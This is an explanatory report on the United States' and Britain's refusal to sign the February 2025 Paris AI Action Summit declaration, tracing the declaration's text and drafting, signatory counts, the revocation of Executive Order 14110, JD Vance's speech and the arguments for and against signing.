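# The United States' refusal to sign the Paris AI Action Summit declaration

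## What the Paris declaration said and who signed it

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the second day, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration, a six-paragraph text titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The signatories included China, India, Japan and Canada. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

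The Paris summit was the third in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, and before New Delhi in February 2026. Britain capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries and kept the agenda to safety, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories and the Seoul declaration had 11. France wanted a larger, more optimistic event about investing in AI and using it, and the longer guest list made agreement harder to reach.

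The United States had signed the statements at both earlier summits, as the Financial Times noted in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Those statements covered the dangers of AI more fully than the Paris declaration did. At Bletchley, governments declared that AI "poses significant risks" and named deliberate misuse and loss of human control among them. In Seoul, they agreed to work out the thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

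### The six paragraphs

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final English text with its list of signatories. The opening paragraph is mostly background. The signatories tie their work to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set for 2030 on issues such as poverty, health and the environment. They also give three principles for action: science, policy standards and "solutions", by which they chiefly mean open AI models that others may download and adapt.

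In the second paragraph, the signatories endorse an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" that would make AI safe, trustworthy and respectful of human rights, and they call for helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The declaration uses the word "diversity" twice, here in reference to "the AI ecosystem" and in the fourth paragraph in the phrase "linguistic diversity". Neither use concerns the workplace diversity programmes then in dispute in the United States.

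The third paragraph is the longest. It opens with a roll call of existing work on AI, from UN resolutions to the G7 and the African Union, and then sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without a few firms dominating the market;
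- uses of AI that are good for jobs and for growth;
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet";
- closer international cooperation, to coordinate governance.

The declaration includes three practical measures. The most substantial is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, computing power, training and auditing tools. Nine governments founded it: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. All nine also backed Current AI, a foundation for open datasets and software that Macron launched at the summit with $400 million. The second measure is an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency. Climate Action reported that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said it would open on 10 April and collect data on the electricity that AI needs. The third is a network of observatories to study how AI affects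 workplaces and training. These observatories would gather information but have no power over companies or governments.

Paragraph four, the most multilateral part of the declaration, deals with governance. The signatories call for "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, innovation, human rights law, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment to start two UN bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. This commitment is about as firm as any in the declaration, but both bodies come from the earlier Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024.

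The declaration covers safety in three sentences in its fifth paragraph. The signatories say the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content, and to continue work on transparency. The declaration omits the thresholds from Seoul. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft shortly before the summit and quoted Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, who found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing of AI systems. People who feared the summit would impose safety rules on AI developers had very little to object to in the text. The last paragraph lists upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference.

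### Legal force

The Council of the European Union classed the declaration as a "non-binding instrument" in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the wording supports this. The signatories "recognize", "underline", "commend" and "look forward", but they set no deadline, no budget for governments to meet and no duty to report, and they created no means of enforcement. The text does not use the word "regulation" or name the EU's own laws on AI and online platforms, although its list of existing initiatives includes the EU's "works". A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

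The public-interest platform, the closest thing to an operational project, was optional even for signatories. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), Italy agreed to the declaration but reserved the right to decide later whether to join the platform, because too few details were available.

A non-binding text can still matter, since diplomats quote agreed language to one another for years. Signing would have put the new US administration on record in favour of the UN panel and dialogue, and of sustainability as a goal for AI policy. That would have been a political drawback, but signing would not have imposed any new rules on American companies.

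### The drafting record

EU documents best show how the text was drafted, because the European Commission needed member governments' approval before it could endorse anything on the EU's behalf. The Commission announced its intention in November 2024 and received authority to negotiate on 2 December. It showed drafts to national delegates on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February it submitted a final version, revised in response to those comments.

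On 5 February the Council asked each government whether it would authorise the endorsement. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave governments until noon the next day to answer yes or no. The Council extended the procedure twice, and by 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, every member state had said yes.

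The draft that Transformer published, dated 30 January, is almost word for word the same as the final text of 11 February. The draft has "XX" for the number of participating countries, and the final version has "over 100". The six priorities are identical, as are the passages on gender equality, the UN bodies and safety.

On 7 February the Council circulated a third version of the text, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and described the change from its previous version as a minor update to the title. In one sentence of the fourth paragraph, the signatories say they have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", whereas in both the leaked draft and the final text they take note of discussions in the international forums that examine AI governance.

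The mapping was probably the work of a summit group that included 29 states. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explained that the group had mapped governance needs and then reviewed existing initiatives. They decided against publishing the review because they could not verify what the organisations had reported about themselves. That may be why the sentence disappeared, though nobody has said so. The final release also has two footnotes that the Council's version lacks. One names the platform's founders, and the other links "multistakeholder dialogues" to an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society.

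The text could still take small edits, such as a swapped sentence and added footnotes, after 27 governments had approved it. But the substance seems to have settled by 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office, and from 6 February any larger change would have meant going back to those governments, or at least risking their objections. An administration that disliked the emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and the UN would have been asking, late in the process, for a different declaration.

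The three versions don't show whether Washington asked for changes, because none carries marked edits or records who wanted what. Their near-identical wording could equally mean that American officials proposed nothing or that they proposed a good deal and France turned them down. There are signs that some kind of talks took place. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* mentions reports of disquiet among US officials over the wording, and Britain's technology minister, Peter Kyle, said on 10 February that his own government "was in negotiations". This does not establish what the Americans proposed, if anything.

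### 10 and 11 February

The summit programme in the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) scheduled a forum of officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups for Monday 10 February and the leaders' plenary session for Tuesday 11 February. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the leaked draft was already a main topic of conversation on the first morning. By Tuesday, the diplomatic newsletter International Intrigue was describing the declaration as in trouble in *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, which also noted that Macron's team had begun to play down the declaration's importance.

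Modi spoke first at the plenary, followed by the US vice president, JD Vance, and then Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance warned against "excessive regulation" and left after his speech, missing Macron's closing address. The summit closed early that afternoon. The regulatory news service MLex reported the declaration at 14:08 GMT (15:08 in Paris) in *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), and neither the United States nor Britain was among the signatories.

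The United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Vance's speech, which many accounts treat as the explanation, came before the list of signatories was released.

### Counting the signatories

Reports of how many signed range from 58 to about 100. Most of the confusion comes from the Élysée, the French president's office, which published two lists under the same date.

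The list that appears to be the earlier one accompanies the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has 73 numbered lines. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57, and Cambodia is missing. The other 15 are organisations as varied as the UN, the OECD, the AI firm Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer association. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the same 73 lines. The Canadian government published the corrected list, which also accompanies the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). It removes the second Estonia, adds Cambodia and keeps only two of the organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total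 of 60 signatories, 58 of them countries.

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counted 60 countries, presumably including the EU and the African Union as states. CSIS counted 61 "countries and regional blocs". Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two bodies, for a total of 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* had 64. Some of the increase is probably real, since the Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, but some may come from counting the EU and the African Union twice. The "around a hundred countries" in Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* looks like the number of countries with participants at the summit.

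All 27 EU members signed individually, and they make up nearly half of the countries on the corrected list. Five of the G7's seven national members signed, all except the United States and Britain. Many other countries with people in Paris are also missing from the list, but that is weak evidence that they refused to sign, since a country could count as taking part through its companies or researchers.

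### The summit's other texts

The Paris declaration was one of several documents from the summit, and we can infer little about a government's position on one from its position on another. A separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI had 91 partners, only ten of them countries, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Some reports did not clearly distinguish the coalition from the declaration. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) presents the coalition as a means of carrying out the declaration, although most of the declaration's signatories did not belong to the coalition.

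Other summit documents included a pledge for employers on AI in the world of work and a declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons, which the main declaration leaves out because a footnote limits it to civil uses. The co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, issued the governance statement in their own names. A country could refuse the main declaration and still sign other summit agreements, as Britain did. The BBC reported that those it signed included agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

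## How US policy on AI changed in January 2025

In December 2024, when the European Commission began negotiating over the Paris declaration, American policy on AI was still based on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed thirteen months earlier. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. The leaked draft of the declaration dates from a week after the replacement order.

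### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, the same week as the Bletchley summit. It was very broad. The Congressional Research Service, in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies, including routine ones such as hiring rules.

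The part that burdened AI companies most required them to tell the government about any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train. Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed in national defence. The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and abilities that posed a serious risk to security. Biden's examples of such abilities were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception.

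Until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions, a simpler test applied. Companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days.

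Companies had to tell officials about their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the finished model, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The reporting section did not give officials the power to stop a release.

Biden also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. He told the Energy Department to build tools to check whether a model could help produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

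In Section 11 of the order, on leadership abroad, Biden directed the secretary of state to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and using its benefits, and to develop common regulatory principles for other countries. The Commerce Department was to plan joint work on technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security was to encourage other governments to adopt American safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Biden promised to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

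Much of the Paris declaration would have fitted this programme. Biden's order included measures against dominant firms, protections for workers and a research agenda for the "sustainable global development" of AI, and each has a counterpart among the declaration's six priorities. An American delegation working under the order would probably still have found too little in the declaration about safety.

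### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were attending the Bletchley summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help the department carry out its duties under Biden's order. It would develop standards for testing advanced models, provide test environments for researchers, and coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries.

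The US AI Safety Institute had only about 30 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). But its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, as Dastin reported for Reuters.

The institute also did much of the work that followed from the earlier summits. In November 2024, it joined bodies from eight other countries and the European Commission in San Francisco to launch a network for sharing research and testing methods. In their mission statement, the members presented the network as building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The United States chaired the network, and France, the host of the next summit, was a member.

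### The revocation and its replacement

Biden's order on AI was one of 78 actions of the previous administration that Trump revoked through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening paragraphs, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

On 23 January, the administration gave its reasons in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), accusing Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle private innovation. The fact sheet mistakenly credits the new order with the revocation. Trump confirmed in a March letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025), that the order of 20 January had done it.

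In Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, Trump declared it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

To carry this out, Trump told his White House advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The review was to begin immediately, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim. The same three advisers had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit an action plan. The Paris summit closed 19 days into that period, so the administration had an overall aim for AI and a list of policies it might drop, but no finished policy of its own.

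### What lapsed and what survived

The repeal had less immediate practical effect than the language suggests. The law firm Mintz (2025) called it partly symbolic because agencies had already produced more than 60 of the studies, guidelines and other products that Biden ordered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise describes the repeal's direct effect as slight, because agencies had essentially finished their tasks.

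That is fair for tasks with a deadline, but less convincing for the continuing ones, which included company reporting and the work abroad. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by David Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers the main programmes. The following summary draws on it and on the texts of the orders.

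| Part of Biden's AI policy | Position after 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reporting by developers of the largest models | Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 but never finished it; on hold |
| Reporting on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | Commerce had proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finished it; on hold |
| Instructions on leadership abroad | Lapsed; the new order has no equivalent |
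| Guidance on how agencies use and buy AI | In place, with revisions due by 24 March |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | In place, subject to review |
| Pilot scheme giving researchers computing power | Likely to continue until its planned end in January 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute | Open, with no decision on its future |

The proposal in the first row was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Robusto doubted that it would survive, since some Republicans in Congress thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting such information. Trump left in force a Biden order from January 2025 that made it easier to build data centres on federal land, as The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, noted.

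The institute survived because Commerce had set it up inside NIST under powers the department already held, rather than under Biden's order. It also had support inside and outside Congress. Robusto's group had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that wanted Congress to give the institute a permanent basis in law, and members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so.

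Still, the institute had lost the order that gave it much of its purpose, and Kelly left on 5 February, five days before the summit. Reports of coming job cuts appeared on 19 February, after the summit. Commerce kept the institute and renamed it in June, although Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, had thought it "effectively done for".

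### The other orders of 20 January

Four more orders from Trump's first day address subjects also in the Paris declaration. If any rule prevented American officials from signing the declaration, it would most likely be in one of these orders.

The order on diversity programmes, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (2025), gave agencies 60 days to close their diversity and "environmental justice" offices and to end "equity" programmes, grants and contracts. It covers only the activities of the federal government and of the organisations it pays. It therefore does not apply to the declaration's wording on inclusion and diversity, though an official might well have disliked that wording.

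The gender order bears more directly on the declaration's wording. In *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), Trump told federal employees to write "sex" and not "gender" in official documents when they apply distinctions between men and women. He also told agencies to stop issuing any statements that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". The declaration lists "gender equality" among many subjects for reflection. Trump defined gender ideology as replacing biological sex with a person's own sense of identity, and a passing reference to equality between men and women does not obviously do that. Still, the order gave a cautious official three weeks into the job a reason to want the phrase removed.

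*Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025) withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set targets for cutting emissions. Its policy section puts American interests first in negotiating "any international agreements" that could damage the economy, not only environmental ones. Trump also told officials who handle international energy agreements to favour economic efficiency and American prosperity in all their foreign dealings on energy. These instructions were relevant to the declaration because it endorses sustainable AI and an observatory on AI's electricity use. However, they only set priorities for negotiators, and it would be hard to show that a statement without binding duties could "damage or stifle" the American economy.

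In the order *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), Trump criticized the UN health agency's handling of Covid-19, its susceptibility to political influence and the size of American payments compared with China's. He also instructed the secretary of state to "cease negotiations" on a planned pandemic agreement. Neither of the January orders on AI policy contains such an explicit instruction to abandon a particular international text.

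### Who went to Paris

Vance led the delegation. A few days before the summit, a spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told Reuters that the delegation would also include Lynne Parker, the office's principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI.

Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff* cited three anonymous sources who said that no technical staff from the institute would attend. Two were close to the planning, and the third had been briefed on it. The article also reported that the administration had cancelled plans to send Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including people from the institute. It described the planned delegation, which could still have changed before the summit.

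Reuters' sources thought the absence of safety staff likely reflected a Commerce Department still in transition, and they cautioned against reading much into it. This is plausible because the institute had just lost its director and the Senate had only begun to consider Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, at the end of January. The sources also expected the international network of safety institutes to have a presence in Paris, and said that American delegates could join its discussions.

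The cancelled trips left the delegation without advice from the people who had been running model tests with other governments. The delegation came from the White House, which Trump had put in charge of writing the new AI policy. The people who ran the tests would have had little to do on the declaration itself, since little of it concerns safety.

### Whether the new orders ruled out signing

None of the six orders that Trump signed in those four days forbids officials to join a non-binding statement on AI, and the president could have approved one at any time without changing the orders. Under Biden, however, the secretary of state had orders to build an international framework for AI, and a delegation that came home without signing would have had to explain why. In February 2025 nobody in the government still had a standing instruction to seek such agreements, and the one stated goal of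 AI policy was American dominance.

The revocation also meant that US domestic policy no longer matched the texts the country had signed at earlier summits. Those texts had mostly committed the United States to things it was already doing. At Bletchley, it signed a warning about misuse and loss of control in the same week that Biden ordered companies to report on models with those dangers. When it agreed at Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk, it already had an institute and an executive order to support the work.

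The repeal of Biden's AI safety rules only partly explains the US refusal to sign. The declaration had dropped the Seoul thresholds and contained no government commitments on testing or company reporting, the areas where the repeal made the most difference. Its emphasis on inclusion, sustainability and the UN clashed more with Trump's orders on diversity, climate and health than with the repeal. Britain also declined to sign that day, although it still had its AI Safety Institute and had made no comparable break with its earlier policy.

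## Why the administration refused, and whether it was right to

Soon after the summit closed, the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, wrote that the US had "declined to set out its reasons". The spokesperson for Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, claimed not to know them, according to a Guardian report that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

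The administration does not seem to have explained its refusal since. It came closest in February 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and advised governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". Any of these points could be a reason for refusing the Paris declaration, but he did not mention it.

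That leaves press reports, mostly anonymous, and inference from Vance's speech. The press reports are better evidence, because they at least concern the text.

### What the press reported

The most direct account of the American reasons comes from an official of a country that signed, who was present for the talks over the text and told the Financial Times that language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The newspaper gave the priority on closer international cooperation as an example. The official was anonymous and spoke for the other side of the disagreement, but no other published account clearly comes from someone who took part in the talks.

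Politico reported a different sticking point, the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI, according to Heise's *AI summit in Paris*. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, in the Times, added that the US had pushed to remove such language. The passages it listed include "taking into account international frameworks", so its account overlaps with the Financial Times's. The Times did not identify its source. If its account is right, the near-identical drafts mean that the US asked for changes and France rejected the requests.

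The timing supports these reports. American objections were already public on Monday 10 February, according to City AM, so journalists cannot have inferred them from the speech Vance gave the next day. But a diplomat or reporter with no inside knowledge could have guessed the objections. Transformer had doubted before the summit that the Trump administration would sign a text with so much about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and the January orders gave reason for the same doubt. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the refusal was unsurprising because the administration's "version of free speech blacklists these terms".

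Two other explanations are less well supported. PYMNTS reported that a source close to the organisers had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation, but this was an outsider's view of the motive, and it fits the declaration's text poorly. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* suggested that China's signature was part of the problem. The Times reported that Vance walked out of Macron's dinner in protest at Chinese comments. But neither The Times nor the Financial Times listed China's participation among the American objections to the declaration, and China had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside the United States.

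### What Vance argued

Vance spoke for fifteen and a half minutes. He said at the start that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and then made four points, which Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives in a full transcript:

- American AI will remain "the gold standard", and the United States wants to be the partner other countries choose;
- excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off";
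- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship";
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, and it will not replace them.

Vance's most interesting argument was that those demanding AI regulation most aggressively were very often incumbents, the companies that already dominate a market. When one of them asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. The argument has some merit, since the fixed costs of complying with a rule are harder for a small firm to bear. But a rule that suits a large company can also protect the public, and governments can write rules that exempt small firms. Biden's reporting duty, for example, applied only to developers training the very largest models.

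Vance's complaints about censorship covered both AI products, such as an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black, and European law. He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, had created "massive regulations" about removing content and policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted rules that protect children from predators, but not rules that keep adults from opinions a government considers false. He also criticized the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for imposing legal costs so high that some small firms block European users. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

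Vance plainly meant China, though he did not name it, when he said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. Speaking a few yards from Zhang Guoqing, the Chinese vice premier, he warned that buying these regimes' subsidised technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

Vance never mentioned the declaration in his speech, but several reports treated the speech as a verdict on it. Gizmodo wrote that he had called the declaration a "massive" set of regulations amounting to "authoritarian censorship". The "massive" regulations were those of the Digital Services Act, as the Law Gazette correctly reported, and Vance used "authoritarian censorship" to describe what American AI must not become. Heise reported that he criticised the EU's AI Act, which he did not name. Hallam asked why the US had declined to sign and answered with quotations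 from the speech.

The speech is still a useful guide to which parts of the declaration the administration might have disliked. The two texts have more in common than the coverage suggested.

| Vance's position | Closest passage in the declaration | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation should not entrench dominant firms | Avoiding market concentration | Similar aim |
| AI should benefit workers | AI that is good for jobs and growth | Similar aim |
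| Governments should not police misinformation | Addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" | Conflict |
| AI needs much more reliable power | Sustainable AI and an observatory on energy use | Tension |
| International regimes should foster AI | Coordinated governance and two UN bodies | Depends on what the bodies do |
| Countries should not partner with authoritarian regimes | None, though China signed | No direct conflict |

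The clearest conflict is over "information integrity", which appears in one sentence of the declaration. An official who shared Vance's view of the Digital Services Act could well have read the phrase as an endorsement of content rules, but the press reports do not list it among the American objections.

Vance also left some room for cooperation, since he objected to a kind of regulation, mainly Europe's, rather than to international rules as such. He said the United States wanted to work with everyone present, and that this required "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI "rather than strangle" it. Near the end he added that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not say what such a regime would contain or which safety concerns he had in mind.

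### Britain's reasons

Britain refused the same text on the same day, but it published a reason. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Ministers kept to this explanation. In a written answer to Parliament in March, Clark (2025) said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but could not agree on every part. In July, Twycross (2025) repeated the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

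That consistency shows that the government had settled on an explanation, which may or may not have been its real motive. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it was vague. Heise relayed reports that the British government saw little point in a declaration without the leading AI power and did not want to oppose the United States. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

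Downing Street insisted, "This isn't about the US." Some evidence supports this. The Times reported that Peter Kyle, the technology minister, said that week that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington and would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that covered American companies. Either policy would have annoyed the Trump administration more than Britain's signature on the declaration.

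CSIS concluded that Britain and the United States had refused for "very different reasons". If the British explanation and the press reports about the Americans are both accurate, Britain wanted more practical detail on global governance and the United States wanted less emphasis on multilateralism, changes that were hard to combine. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of what a government thinks about AI safety.

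### The case for refusing

Vance's American supporters mostly defended the speech without discussing the declaration. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that earlier summits had been gloomy and that campaigners had used them to try to slow or even pause AI development. It also argued that layers of European regulation hurt both Europe and the United States by weakening Western technology companies and leaving a gap for autocratic governments to fill. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also welcomed the move away from safety. He wanted governments to rely mainly on existing laws and add new AI rules only in proportion to risk.

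These arguments are about regulation, and the declaration contains no regulations. Someone could agree with everything Vance said about regulation and still sign it. If the administration refused because it thought the text itself was excessive regulation, it was mistaken.

A better argument is that non-binding commitments can shape later law. Once governments have agreed on a phrase, officials can build standards or programmes around it, legislators can borrow from those, and a government that endorsed the phrase is in a weak position to object. For example, the OECD adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019, with the support of the first Trump administration, and the EU later modelled the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's.

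People also read things into vague texts. The Law Gazette described the Paris declaration as a statement "in support of AI regulation" and quoted it as demanding a "strong, inclusive global governance framework", but the declaration contains no such sentence.

The administration took a similar view of another non-binding text, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. On 4 March 2025, three weeks after the summit, the American diplomat Edward Heartney told the UN General Assembly that the goals advanced a programme of "soft global governance", Global News reported. A message on an ICANN mailing list quotes him as saying that they did so despite being "framed in neutral language", and that the United States would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. Heartney was not talking about AI, but officials who already held this view in February would have had a straightforward reason not to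 sign a declaration tied to the same goals.

The soft-law argument is strongest for the passages on the goals and the two UN bodies, which have institutions behind them. It is weaker for a word like "inclusive", which is so general that it would be hard to base a law on. The OECD example is also an argument for taking part, because doing so gave the United States a say in the wording that others later borrowed.

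Herbie Bradley, the former UK AI Safety Institute employee who had found so little in the leaked draft, made a simpler argument. He told Transformer that if the final version was similar, signing would not be in the new administration's interests, and Britain should then consider refusing too. This argument is limited but persuasive, because even a small political disadvantage is enough to justify staying out if a text offers a government nothing it wants.

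Tim Flagg, chief executive of the British trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign and questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the AI industry's growing need for energy. The declaration calls for sustainable AI but doesn't specify what should happen when sustainability conflicts with that need.

### Critics who wanted a stronger text

Some of the people most worried about AI also opposed the declaration. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Another expert, who spoke anonymously, wanted governments to say they would prepare for companies to build AI as general as human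 intelligence within a few years.

The weakness these critics complained of was partly the organisers' choice. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction".

Their position shows that one could care a great deal about safety and still refuse to sign. But it does little to justify the American refusal, because a government that shared their concern would have asked for the Seoul thresholds back, or for commitments on testing. The United States is not reported to have objected that the declaration did too little about safety, and Vance told the summit that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

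### The case for signing

The most detailed reply to Vance came from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green concluded that several of his arguments favoured the declaration. They noted that he and the declaration shared aims on market concentration and workers, but doubted that the administration would pursue those aims through serious antitrust enforcement or labour protection.

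On free speech, they argued that countries with different histories can reasonably set different standards, and that an "America First" policy has to let other nations put their own interests first too. They thought the declaration left room for such differences. That does not fully answer Vance, since European law binds American companies operating in Europe, but it would have done so whether or not the United States signed. On energy, they conceded that there was a trade-off and called it an open question.

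Given the overlap, the Americans could have signed without contradicting much of what Vance said, but what they would have gained is a separate question. Tasioulas and colleagues argued that democracies need a shared approach to counter authoritarian uses of AI. In *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology and sat on the summit's steering committee, called it "stunning" that discussion of safe and reliable AI had been left to the Chinese. Zhang had told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, and the American refusal made that offer look more cooperative. However, China had also signed the declaration, which made it an awkward basis for a democratic alliance.

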